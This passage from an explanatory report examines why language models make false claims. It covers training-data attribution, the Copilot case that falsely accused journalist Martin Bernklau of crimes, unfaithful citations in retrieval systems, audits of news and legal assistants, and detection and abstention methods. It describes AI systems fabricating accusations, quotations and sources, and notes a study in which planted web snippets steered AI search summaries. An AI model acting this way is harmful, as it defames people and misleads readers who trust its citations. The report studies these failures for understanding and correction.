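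Word order also mattered, since passages had a significant influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the answer. If ChatGPT behaved similarly, a page that mentions Freistetter before Spektrum might have had little influence on its answer to a question that begins with Spektrum.

### How often influential documents state the fact

Fact tracing is the search for training examples that cause a model to produce a given fact. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) traced 5,415 facts. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages, and scored every passage for every fact.

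TrackStar compresses each gradient to about 65,000 numbers and compares the direction of each document's gradient with the direction of the answer's gradient. It ignores the size of the gradients so that long, irrelevant passages don't dominate the results. The compressed gradients still fill 87 terabytes, while OLMoTrace uses 40 terabytes of disk space for about 29 times as many tokens.

For each fact, the team took the ten highest-ranked passages and checked whether at least one of them stated the fact. They also measured how much the probability of the right answer rose, on average, when they trained the finished model for one more step on one of the passages. For comparison, they used BM25 and Gecko, a search model that compares the meaning of texts.

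| Method | Facts for which a top-ten passage states the fact | Average rise in the right answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

Ordinary search is thus much better at finding passages that state a fact, while TrackStar is better at finding passages that make the model more likely to state it. The second measure somewhat favours TrackStar, because a training step moves the weights along the same kind of gradient that TrackStar uses to rank passages. It also measures the effect of an extra step at the end of training, not the passage's effect when the model first trained on it.

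A separate test on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences gave a similar result. One more training step on sentences that stated the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for TrackStar's choices. The test also showed that small benchmarks can be misleading. In Chang and colleagues' replication, the earlier influence method from *TRAK* (2023) scored 0.401 when it ranked about 300 sentences per fact, where 1 means that a correct sentence always comes first. When it ranked all 19.6 million sentences, it scored 0.001.

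For facts that occur 100 to 1,000 times in C4, close to 40% of TrackStar's top passages stated the fact, and about another 40% mentioned at least part of one of the names. A second model labeled each passage as stating the fact or not, and about one in eight labels was wrong in a manual check. Simple text matching identified passages that only mentioned a name.

It is easy to see why some passages ranked highly without stating the fact. For the prompt "Disneyland is named after" and the right answer, "Walt Disney", the top-ranked passage was about Gerlaw City, which is named after Robert Gerlaw. The passage has the same form as the answer but a different subject. In another case, the model correctly answered that a man called Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa. The top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California who writes about Ethiopia. The answer may have been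 a lucky guess from the first name, and the search is useful because nobody could tell this from the answer alone.

The team also traced 1,592 of the model's wrong answers. In 28.5% of these cases, at least one top passage stated the "wrong" answer, but many of those answers were acceptable. For example, the test expected "comedian" as Ricky Gervais's occupation, and the model answered "actor". The share for answers that were actually false is therefore lower than 28.5%. Most of the top passages were only partial matches. When the model wrongly gave English as the language of something called "Présent", one top passage was a website notice that repeated "Sorry, this entry is only available in English".

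These proportions may not hold for current chat models, which are larger and learn from far more text. Chang and colleagues found that influential passages were more likely to contain the fact as models grew and trained for longer.

### What a search could find about the editor

If a search of ChatGPT's training data had turned up a page calling Freistetter the editor in chief of Spektrum, that page would be the obvious candidate for the source of the false answer. OpenAI could test it with an extra training step, as Chang and colleagues did, and leave it out when training the next model. But ChatGPT might have given the same answer without that page.

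The search would more likely have found many accurate pages linking the man to the magazine, such as his articles and columns. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes a proposal that hallucinations arise when such misleading associations outweigh the correct ones. An investigator could check this by counting the pages that mention Spektrum with Freistetter and those that mention it with Lingenhöhl.

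In that case, no single document would have caused the error. Suppose 5,000 accurate pages each lower the loss on "Freistetter" by 0.001. If the effects add up, they lower it by 5 and make the name about 150 times as likely. Removing any one page would change the name's probability by only 0.1%. Removing all of them would probably prevent the error, but the model would also lose true information about what Freistetter writes. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) finds that redundant documents also make attribution methods less accurate.

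OLMoTrace could make an answer of this kind look well supported. Suppose the answer is "Florian Freistetter was the editor in chief of Spektrum der Wissenschaft". One page might contain "Florian Freistetter was the first speaker" and another "Carsten Könneker was the editor in chief of Spektrum der Wissenschaft". Both statements could be true. The matches overlap at "was the", so the tool would merge them and highlight the whole false sentence. A user would have to open the pages to notice that neither contains it.

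The search might also find nothing that connects the name with the magazine, which would suggest that the answer was a guess, as with Adam Kalai's birthday. But a failed word-for-word search doesn't prove there was no source. An answer in English would not match a German page that calls Freistetter "Chefredakteur". *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a similar weakness with copied computer code. Renaming variables breaks the match into short fragments that many programs share, so the true source no longer ranks first.

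### Models with secret training data

These methods all require the training data, and influence functions also require the model's weights. Outsiders therefore cannot use them on a model whose developer publishes only the weights. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) lists GPT-4, Claude and Gemini as models that outsiders cannot examine this way. OLMoTrace works for any model if the operator has the training text, so OpenAI could run such a search on its own data.

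Outsiders can instead study open models, whose training data is growing. Ai2 released OLMo 3 with a collection of 9.3 trillion tokens (InfoQ, 2025). If an OLMo model made the same mistake about Spektrum's editor, researchers could trace it to the training data, but the result would be only indirect evidence about ChatGPT.

Researchers with access to the training data still have to decide which attribution method to trust. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make about a document's influence. Anyone who publishes such a claim should therefore also report the results of other methods.

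### Evidence from outside the training data

Checking whether an answer is false doesn't require the training data. *HART* (Liang, 2026) presents a system that takes a hallucinated passage and searches for evidence about the same claim. It first compares the passage by meaning with 34,943 evidence texts from Wikipedia and official websites, and a slower model then ranks the best candidates.

HART ranked a suitable text first for 80% of the false passages written by a Qwen model, compared with 11% for BM25. For a Mistral model, the figures were 75% and 10%. This was easier than searching the web because the collection contained only evidence gathered for these passages when the dataset was built. A person or another program must also mark the false passage before HART can start.

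HART uses only the text to assign each error to one of five mechanisms, such as "entity mismatch" or "reasoning failure". The paper describes the result as "causal tracing", but HART doesn't examine the training data or the weights of the two models. Its assignments were 83.3% accurate. However, about 84% of the errors in the dataset are in one category, "fabrication heuristic", so a program that always gave that label would probably do about as well.

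For the editor question, a system like HART could return the catalogue entry that lists Daniel Lingenhöhl as chief editor in June 2021. The entry would be good evidence that ChatGPT's answer was wrong, even if ChatGPT was never trained on it. But it would not explain why the model named Freistetter, since the training pages that made the model likely to name him may never have mentioned who the editor was.

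## False claims from assistants that cite their sources

In 2024, Martin Bernklau, a journalist from the German city of Tübingen, typed his name and town into Microsoft's Copilot to see how it would present his articles. Copilot searches the web and links to its sources, so it didn't have to rely on stored knowledge alone. But according to heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*, it described a 54-year-old Martin Bernklau who had confessed in court to child abuse. In a television report available in translation on the video platform alugha, Bernklau recalls that Copilot also described him as a 37-year-old drug addict who had escaped and taken a hostage. It added his address, his phone number and directions.

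Bernklau had committed none of these crimes. He had reported on trials in Tübingen for decades, and the accusations resembled cases he had covered. The Register's *Microsoft Bing Copilot accuses reporter of crimes he covered* (2024) adds that Copilot also named him as the author of a play about the serial killer Fritz Haarmann, which it had found on his culture blog.

### Where the accusations came from

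The usual explanation for Copilot's false accusations is Bernklau's byline. In Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024), Simon Thorne, who teaches computing at Cardiff Metropolitan University, argues that Bernklau's name appeared so often beside reports of abuse, violence and fraud that a model came to associate him with words about those crimes. The suspected link between Freistetter's name and Spektrum is similar. But the training data is secret, so Thorne can only presume that it included the articles. Bernklau also blames his court reporting, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered*, but he had no more access to the system than any other user.

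Thorne's explanation leaves out the web search. Bernklau told The Register that he had also entered the name of a criminal judge he knew, and that Copilot presented the judge as the offender in a sexual abuse case. The judge had ruled on that case a few weeks earlier, and the offender was a psychotherapist. The ruling was probably too recent to be in the model's training data, so Copilot probably found a report by searching and named the wrong person in it as the offender. It may have made the same error with Bernklau's articles, perhaps partly because of an association learned in training. None of these accounts includes the pages that Copilot retrieved, which an investigator would need to settle the question.

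After Bavaria's data protection office contacted Microsoft, the accusations disappeared, but Copilot produced them again three days later. Bernklau later had the impression that Microsoft had blocked his name completely. By late September 2024, Nieman Lab reports, Copilot gave a prepared reply that described the error and cleared him. Microsoft told The Register that it had taken "appropriate and immediate action" and that it advises users to check the links. Microsoft's terms of use rule out liability for Copilot's answers.

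Prosecutors declined to bring charges because no real person had written the accusations. *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes* (Ibrahim, May 2026) describes what is evidently the same case and reports that the journalist's legal action initially failed.

A blocked name or a prepared reply protects only the person who complained. It does not stop the program from confusing reporters or judges with defendants, so it would not have helped the judge in Bernklau's test. Blocking a name also removes true information about the person.

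### How retrieval puts documents into the prompt

Engineers call the combination of retrieval and a language model retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, describe a typical system, which they built to answer questions from Wikipedia:

1. A program cuts Wikipedia into passages of 100 tokens and puts the page title in front of each one.
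2. For each question, BM25, the formula that rewards shared words, selects 30 passages.
3. A second search model compares their content with the question more closely and passes the best five to the language model.
4. The language model predicts which of the five are relevant and which to cite. It then writes an answer without citations and another with them.

Retrieval lets a model answer questions about events after its training and about facts that rarely appear in its training text. It also gives readers a page to check, but errors can arise at every step.

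The system may not search at all, or its search may fail. A reporter at The Register asked Copilot for articles he had written, and it listed titles that fitted his usual topics but did not exist. When he tried again, it linked to real articles. The first list probably came from stored knowledge, though Copilot gave him no way to tell.

A search can also return the wrong documents or miss recent ones. In 2025, Copilot gave wrong results for Portugal's parliamentary elections because it overlooked the vote in May of that year, according to Reporter.gr's *Διεθνής μελέτη αποκαλύπτει σοβαρά λάθη και παραπληροφόρηση από βοηθούς Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης*. Some of the best documents may be unavailable to the assistant. *Revealed*, by the British think tank the Institute for Public Policy Research, examined the sources that four AI tools used for news. The BBC was absent from the answers of ChatGPT and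 Gemini, partly because it has tried to block AI companies from its content. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, used the BBC for 52.5% of the news questions. ChatGPT used the Guardian, which has a licensing agreement with OpenAI, in 58% of its answers.

The retrieved page may be false. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026), a newsletter on misinformation, describes a Cornell Tech preprint in which researchers planted text in comments, posts and edits on sites that AI search tools often use. A 13-word snippet was enough to affect the tools' summaries. A model that repeats a false snippet is following its source, as it does when it answers "London" to the prompt about Poland, so its claim is false even though its citation is correct.

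Even with a suitable and truthful page, the model can misread it, as Copilot seems to have done with the judge.

Finally, a claim may come from the model's weights and get its citation afterwards. Some systems are designed to let the model write an answer first and then search for pages that seem to support it. Others show the model some documents, let it answer, and run a separate search for citations. Wallat and colleagues point out that citations added this way cannot show where the claim came from.

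An assistant can cite irrelevant sources for a correct answer. After the German broadcaster SWR reported on Bernklau's case, a writer at The Decoder asked Copilot who Bernklau was. Copilot correctly replied that an AI system had falsely accused him. Its sources included videos about the opening of a Hitler museum, the Nuremberg trials and a footballer singing the national anthem, and only the fourth video was Bernklau's.

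Citations can also be correct but useless. In one of Wallat and colleagues' examples, the question is how long a character called Gabby is in a coma in "The Choice". The answer is three months, and the model cites several documents for the words "novel" and "the choice", but none for "three months". A score averaged over all citations would give the model credit for these, even though the only claim the user asked about has no source.

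### Whether a citation reflects what the model used

A person who cites a page usually means that the information came from it. For a language model, Wallat and colleagues separate two properties. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement. To be faithful, it must meet three conditions:

- The document was among those that the system retrieved.
- The document supports the statement.
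- The document had a causal effect on the statement.

Suppose a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany. One retrieved document says so, and another says that Berlin has the best nightlife. Citing the first document is faithful if the model took the answer from it. If the model instead produced "Berlin" from stored knowledge and then picked that document because it agrees, the citation is correct but unfaithful, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. A model that only looks for the word "Berlin" might also cite the document about nightlife, which would be both incorrect and unfaithful.

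The finished answer looks the same whether the model used the first document or only found it afterwards. The team therefore tested whether irrelevant text could attract citations. They used Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that Cohere trained specifically to answer from documents. They started with 1,444 real questions from the Natural Questions collection.

The model first answered each question with citations. The team then took a statement the model had given a citation for, usually two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of another passage. They asked the question again with the altered passage in the prompt and checked whether the model now cited that passage for the same statement.

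| Passage that received the extra words | Questions | Model cited the altered passage |
|---|---|---|
| Random passage | 1,344 | 12% |
| Passage that the model had judged relevant but not cited | 702 | 57% |
| Passage that the model had cited for something else | 829 | 55% |

The new answer repeated the original statement in only 63 to 70% of cases, and the other cases could not count. For random passages, the 12% is 116 of 936 cases.

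This is decent evidence that Command R+ sometimes cites a passage because it contains the right words. But the paper's abstract goes too far in suggesting that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. That figure comes from passages the team had altered to attract a citation, so it doesn't measure how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. The model could also have taken its answer from the original source and cited the altered passage as well. And if a passage was already relevant, adding the missing words may make it really support the statement. If a text about the world's largest penguins ends with "Emperor penguin", many readers would take that as the answer. The figure for random passages is much lower, which fits this last objection.

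A more direct test would be to change the fact in the cited document. If the first document gave Bonn as the capital of Germany and the model still answered "Berlin" and cited it, the document could not have been the source. Wallat and colleagues write that faithful citations should pass this test, but they did not run it. AtMan could also test whether the answer depends on the cited passage, but a low score would be ambiguous, as in the Rome example. The experiment also covers only one model from 2024, in a compressed form that fits on a single processor.

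Correctness matters more than faithfulness to a reader who is willing to read the source. A page stating that Berlin is the capital supports the answer whether or not the model used it. Wallat and colleagues have a stronger case for faithfulness in law and medicine, where the documents are complex and a reader may not be able to judge whether they support the claim. That reader has to trust that the model worked from the document, and an unfaithful citation makes that trust unjustified.

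### An audit of news assistants

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is one of the largest tests of how assistants handle news. The BBC led the project for the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They judged whether each answer was accurate, was supported by its sources, separated opinion from fact, avoided editorialising, and gave enough context for a non-expert reader.

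In the full report by the EBU and BBC, 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, and 20% of the answers had significant problems with accuracy, including outdated information. Including minor issues, 81% of the answers had a problem, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

The 45% covers much more than wrong answers, although news reports often presented it as the share of answers that were wrong. It could include true answers with missing or misleading sources and accurate answers without enough context. The 20% is closer to a rate of false answers, but it includes claims that had once been true. A sourcing issue can still be as harmful as a false fact if the answer attributes a claim to a broadcaster that never made it.

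Gemini accounted for much of the total, with significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers. Every other assistant was below 25%. Gemini had a significant issue of any kind in 76% of its answers. If each assistant gave a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 17% for sourcing issues and about 35% for issues of any kind. All four assistants could search the web, so the type of product doesn't determine the error rate.

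Some errors in the study look like failures to find or use current pages. Gemini denied that two astronauts had been stranded on the International Space Station after flying there in a Boeing capsule, and called the idea a misinterpretation. Perplexity wrongly claimed that the Portuguese broadcaster RTP had published nothing about accusations that Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. RTP's journalists also found invented links and false quotations. The assistants almost never declined to answer, so when a search failed, they usually gave a poor answer instead of saying that they had found nothing suitable.

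In an earlier BBC study, from February 2025, 51% of answers to questions about BBC news had significant issues. The comparable figure fell to 37% in the later study.

The people who assessed the answers work for broadcasters, which compete with assistants for an audience. The EBU (2025) also used the results to press regulators for stricter enforcement of existing law. That doesn't invalidate the findings, but an assessor's views can affect judgments such as whether an answer has enough context. It would be useful for an independent team to assess the answers without knowing which assistant wrote each one.

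Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa, a Polish readership research body, presented a replication in January 2026. Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, reports that its results were close to those from other countries. The EBU had wanted to repeat its study regularly, but in July 2026 it was still citing the 2025 figures (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). Companies have replaced or updated the assistants since the 2025 study, so its figures are not error rates for the assistants of late 2026.

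### An audit of legal research tools

Some legal assistants search curated collections of cases and statutes instead of the open web. These collections should contain fewer false or irrelevant documents. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested whether this is enough to prevent hallucinations. They wrote more than 200 legal questions and registered them before the test so that they couldn't later drop any with inconvenient results. They put the questions to Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, to Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters, and to GPT-4 for comparison. People checked every answer.

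The team counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or falsely claimed that a source supported a statement. A correct statement of the law that cited an irrelevant case as support therefore counted as a hallucination. A definition based only on truth would miss this error, even though a lawyer who copied the citation into a court filing would be in trouble.

The three legal tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4. Westlaw's tool hallucinated at nearly twice the rate of the other two, and only 42% of its answers were accurate. About a quarter of its answers were neither accurate nor hallucinated, for example because the tool declined to answer. Retrieval from a good collection reduced hallucinations, but they were still too frequent for a lawyer to rely on the answers without checking them.

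One reason is that judgments usually set out the arguments of both sides before they reach a decision, and they discuss earlier cases that the court may then reject. A model that retrieves the right judgment can therefore still present the losing side's argument as the law. Copilot made the same kind of mistake when it presented the judge as the offender.

The 42% and the EBU's 45% are not comparable. Magesh and colleagues chose questions to expose weaknesses in legal tools, whereas the broadcasters asked about news and also judged answers on style and context. The legal tools have also changed since 2024, so their ranking may be out of date.

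In 2025, the High Court of England and Wales warned in *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* that AI tools may cite sources that don't exist or attribute invented quotations to real ones. Lawyers who use these tools for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before they advise a client or address a court. They can discover an invented case fairly easily, because a search of the official records won't find it, but an invented quotation takes longer to discover because they have to read the real judgment.

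### A summary that its links did not support

In a 2026 German case, two Munich publishing companies sued Google over its AI Overviews. According to the regional court (LG München I, 2026), when somebody searched for the publisher's online shop, Google's search box suggested adding the word "Betrugsmasche", meaning "scam". The overview for that search began with "Yes" and stated that there were signs of fraud or that the company was known for dubious practices. It listed typical features of the alleged scam, such as subscription traps and bills after phone calls that had never taken place, and ended with advice for victims.

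The first source was a law firm's warning about a different business and did not mention the publishers. The overview connected the publishers with that business and claimed that they often changed their names, but the court found that none of the linked pages contained either claim. According to the publishers, the overview included information about other companies.

A likely explanation is that the search matched the word "scam" with pages about real scams, and the model then applied their contents to the company in the question. The query would have made this more likely because it already linked the company with fraud. But the judgment doesn't establish what the model received, which may have included more than the linked pages.

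Google argued that the claims were not baseless, pointing to bad reviews and to forum posts in which customers complained about unfulfilled subscriptions, unjustified reminders and changes of name. Some of the overview may therefore have had support somewhere on the web, but that is little help to a reader if the linked pages contain no such claims.

Google also argued that it merely summarised other people's content, that users could check the links, and that they knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected these arguments and held that the overview combined and evaluated its sources in its own words, and so made new statements for which Google was responsible. It also held that a claim isn't excused because users could disprove it through further research. The judges compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, which many people read without opening the paper. They added that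 the feature would lose much of its value if users had to check every link.

The decision is unusual because German courts normally hold a search engine liable for other people's pages only after somebody has notified it of an obvious violation, whereas the Munich court treated Google as directly liable (Oxford Law Blogs, 2026). The court also noted that Google could check an overview against its source pages more easily than it could check whether those pages were true. The attention-based detectors described earlier are meant to do the first kind of check, but they make many mistakes on natural text.

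The ruling is an interim injunction, and the court refused part of the publishers' request. RMIT reports that Google was expected to appeal and that a Berlin court had taken a different view in a trademark case. Google said that the overwhelming majority of its AI responses are accurate and that they reflect information on the web. The overview had changed before the judgment, and a later version included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious business.

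### Whether readers check the sources

Microsoft and Google both relied on users being able to follow the links, but surveys suggest that most don't. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to sources, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026), a comment article in the trade magazine Press Gazette. The true share of answers that people check is probably lower, since someone who clicks only occasionally can also answer "yes". IPPR reports that Google users are almost half as likely to click on a news link when an AI Overview is present.

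Links can increase trust even if nobody opens them. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite* (Reeves, 2026) describes a survey in which trust in an answer depended on the news organisations it named. This trust is reasonable if the organisation published the claim. If the citation is wrong, the answer gains credibility from a publisher that never supported it, and readers may blame that publisher for the error.

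To learn whether a link helps people recognise a particular false answer, researchers have to show them right and wrong answers with and without sources, because surveys can't measure this. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment in which 308 participants answered factual questions with the help of a language model's responses. The researchers varied whether each response was right, whether it included an explanation, and whether it included sources.

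Explanations made people rely more on the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. This is a problem because a model can explain a false answer as fluently as a true one, and a reader who doesn't know the subject can't judge the added detail. When an explanation contradicted itself, people relied less on wrong answers, presumably because they could notice the contradiction without outside knowledge.

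Sources also reduced reliance on wrong answers. This is the best evidence here in favour of citations, so the surveys don't justify dismissing them. But the participants had a definite question to answer and knew they were in a study. Somebody who glances at an overview while shopping has less reason to open a link. The benefit also depends on the linked page. A page that contradicts the answer clearly warns the reader, but one on the same subject that neither confirms nor contradicts it may be reassuring.

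Confident wording also affects how much people trust an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the probability the model gave to them. They call the difference the calibration gap. If people think an answer has an 80% chance of being right and the model's own probability is 60%, the gap is 20 points. The experiments used multiple-choice and short-answer questions, and participants saw the model's explanations but not its probabilities.

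People who read the models' default explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made them more confident, although the answers were no more accurate. The researchers then changed the wording of the explanations to express more or less certainty, depending on the model's probability. The calibration gap narrowed, and people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

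Better wording can only express doubt that is already in the model's probabilities, so it has the same limit as penalties for wrong answers. It would do little when the model misreads a document and so gives a false claim a high probability.

Copilot expressed no doubt in its statements about Bernklau. When he asked whether he was really a convicted father, it replied that he was, and that it was unfortunate for someone with such a criminal past to have a family. If it had linked to one of his court reports, a reader who opened the page would have found both the crime and the name Martin Bernklau. An attention map could have highlighted the same words, but the reader would still have had to notice that the name was the byline.

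## Methods that reduce false claims and what they cost

Most people never open the sources an assistant cites, so checking an answer before it appears could stop errors that a link would not. Researchers have tried repeating a question to see whether the answer changes, training models to abstain when they are likely to be wrong, and using a model's internal activity to find and correct false claims. All of these methods reduced false claims in experiments, but they also required extra computing or labelled examples, or withheld some correct answers.

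### Asking the same question ten times

DeepSeek-V3 gave a different date each time Kalai and colleagues asked it for Adam Kalai's birthday. Arbitrary guesses often vary like this, which is why comparing just two answers from the same model removed many errors in their SimpleQA test. Semantic entropy is a finer measure that uses more answers. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at the University of Oxford compute it in three steps:

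1. The model answers the question ten times.
2. A program sorts the answers by meaning. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. The team used GPT-3.5 to judge this.
3. The program computes the entropy, which measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + …)

Each p is the probability of one group, based on the probabilities the model gave to the answers in it. If a company doesn't reveal those probabilities, using each group's share of the ten answers works about as well.

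Suppose the journalist had asked ChatGPT ten times who edited Spektrum der Wissenschaft in 2021. The table shows four possible results.

| Ten answers | Shares | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Five Freistetter, three Könneker, two Lingenhöhl | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.03 |
| Ten different names | 0.1 each | 2.30 |
| Ten times Lingenhöhl | 1 | 0 |
| Ten times Freistetter | 1 | 0 |

The first value is 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.2 × 1.61. A program that abstains whenever the entropy is above 0.5 would withhold this answer, but it would not identify the correct name, which received only two votes. In the last row, it would give the false name, because ten matching answers have an entropy of zero whether they are true or false.

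This can happen even if the model isn't certain. If it gave Freistetter's name a probability of 90% in each attempt, all ten answers would match about 35% of the time.

Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning, so differences in wording are not mistaken for doubt. "Florian Freistetter" and "The editor was Dr. Freistetter" count as the same answer, so the remaining variation is in who the model names as editor. Across five sets of questions and six open models with 7 to 70 billion weights, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 79.0, where 50 is chance. Entropy without grouping scored 69.1, asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 69.8, and a classifier trained on the model's internal vectors scored 68.7.

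The grouping can also go wrong. One model sometimes gave 1 October 1998 and sometimes only 1998 as the launch date of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service. The program treated these as different answers and so flagged a correct one.

Longer texts take more work to check because a paragraph can contain both true and false claims. Farquhar and colleagues checked 150 claims about 21 people in short biographies written by GPT-4. They split each biography into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and had GPT-4 generate three new answers to every question. With two questions per claim, a biography of seven claims would require 42 extra answers, plus the work of writing the questions and comparing the answers.

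### A lower score in a newer test

Semantic entropy did much worse in a larger comparison, *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets under the same conditions. The table gives the AUROC on question answering for semantic entropy and two detectors that need only one answer, perplexity and SAPLMA. Perplexity measures how improbable the answer's tokens were on average. SAPLMA is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal vectors.

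| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 62.5 | 66.0 | 59.0 | 58.7 |
| Perplexity | 76.0 | 71.2 | 66.6 | 67.2 |
| SAPLMA probe | 81.0 | 76.0 | 80.9 | 74.0 |

Part of the drop may come from differences between the experiments. Li and colleagues used five answers per question instead of ten, and they included multiple-choice questions and questions about a supplied passage, while the Oxford team used only open questions without passages. The probe also had an advantage because it was trained on 60% of each dataset and then tested on other questions from the same dataset. In the Oxford experiments, a similar classifier did worse on questions from a different dataset.

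Perplexity needs no training and no repeated answers, yet it beat semantic entropy on question answering for all four models. Developers should therefore try perplexity first and generate repeated answers only if doing so improves detection on their own questions. Neither method is a general solution, because none of the 16 detectors reached an AUROC of 70 on summaries with any of these models.

### Falsehoods that a model repeats

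Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied self-consistent errors, the case in the last row of the editor table. They counted an error as self-consistent if the model's most probable answer was wrong and 15 more randomly sampled answers all meant the same thing. On science questions answered by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 88.2 for detecting errors that varied and 46.1 for detecting self-consistent ones.

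The second figure follows almost from the definition, because a self-consistent error has an entropy of about zero and no right answer can score lower. The results for other detectors are more informative. The score of a probe trained on the same kind of question fell from 92.5 to 79.2, so these errors also look more like correct answers inside the model. Cheang and colleagues found something similar for errors that rely on a real association with the subject.

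As models in the Qwen and Llama families grew, errors that varied when the same question was asked again became much rarer. The number of self-consistent errors, where the model repeats the same wrong answer, stayed about the same or rose slightly. A method that detects errors by looking for variation would therefore catch a smaller share of them in larger models.

A second model can help detect false claims, because different models often repeat different falsehoods. A Llama model with 70 billion weights consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where a Qwen model with 14 billion made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues gave the first model's answer to a second model, trained a probe on the second model's vectors, and combined its score with that of a probe on the first model. This raised the AUROC on the smaller Llama model's self-consistent errors from 79.2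 to 86.6. In a similar test on a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, a second model with only 3 billion weights produced a small gain, and one with 70 billion produced a larger gain.

In long answers, repeated sampling also tends to miss false claims that build on earlier false claims. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, tested four Qwen models with up to 8 billion weights. Semantic entropy was 28 to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first one in a run, and the later ones were nearly four times as common. In the largest model, the estimated share of unsupported claims rose from 21% at the start of an answer to about 42% at the end.

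This makes it plausible that semantic entropy misses more errors late in an answer. The averages alone don't establish how many it misses, because that also depends on the entropy of true claims at the same point. The result comes from a single-author preprint, so an independent replication would be valuable.

Chakrabarti also used a stronger model to steer a weaker one as it wrote. A program compared the probabilities that the two models gave to each possible next token. Where the models diverged strongly, the program shifted probability away from tokens on which their disagreement was unusually large or small. The rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35 to 74% in six models, although these figures use the best setting for each model. The method has limited practical value because anyone who can run the stronger model at every step could usually let it write the answer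 instead.

### Rewards for abstaining

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) built a penalty for wrong answers into training. A response earned 1 point if it was right, 0 if the model abstained and −1 if it was wrong, as on a test that deducts one point for each wrong answer.

The training algorithm, called GRPO, lets the model write a group of responses to each question and compares their rewards:

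advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

It then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The table shows how this affects an abstention in a group of four responses. The right-or-wrong reward gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for everything else.

| Responses in the group | Advantage of abstaining, three-way reward | Advantage of abstaining, right-or-wrong reward |
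|---|---|---|
| Two wrong, two abstentions | 1.00 | 0 |
| One right, two wrong, one abstention | 0.30 | −0.58 |
| Three right, one abstention | −1.73 | −1.73 |

In the first row, all four responses get the same right-or-wrong reward, so the model learns nothing from the question, whereas the three-way reward makes abstaining more likely. In the last row, both rewards make abstaining less likely, which is sensible because the model can usually answer that question.

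Wei and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights on questions from CRAG, a factual benchmark. They tested it on other CRAG questions, with and without retrieved documents. All figures are percentages of the questions.

| Version of the model | Right, with documents | Wrong | Abstained | Right, without documents | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 | 40.1 | 44.5 | 15.4 |
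| Fine-tuned on right answers | 50.7 | 49.3 | 0 | 28.9 | 71.1 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned to abstain (R-Tuning) | 48.4 | 33.1 | 18.5 | 25.8 | 39.5 | 34.7 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 | 42.8 | 57.2 | 0 |
| Three-way reward | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 38.7 | 16.3 | 45.0 |

With documents, the three-way reward produced about four fewer right answers per 100 questions than the right-or-wrong reward, but 20 fewer wrong ones. The model trained with it also gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the original model. Without documents, it abstained on almost half of the questions and gave slightly fewer right answers than before training. Right answers fell more for a Qwen model. Averaged over four benchmarks without documents, they fell from 22.7% to 18.6%, while errors fell from 61.4% to 12.9%.

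### Needless refusals

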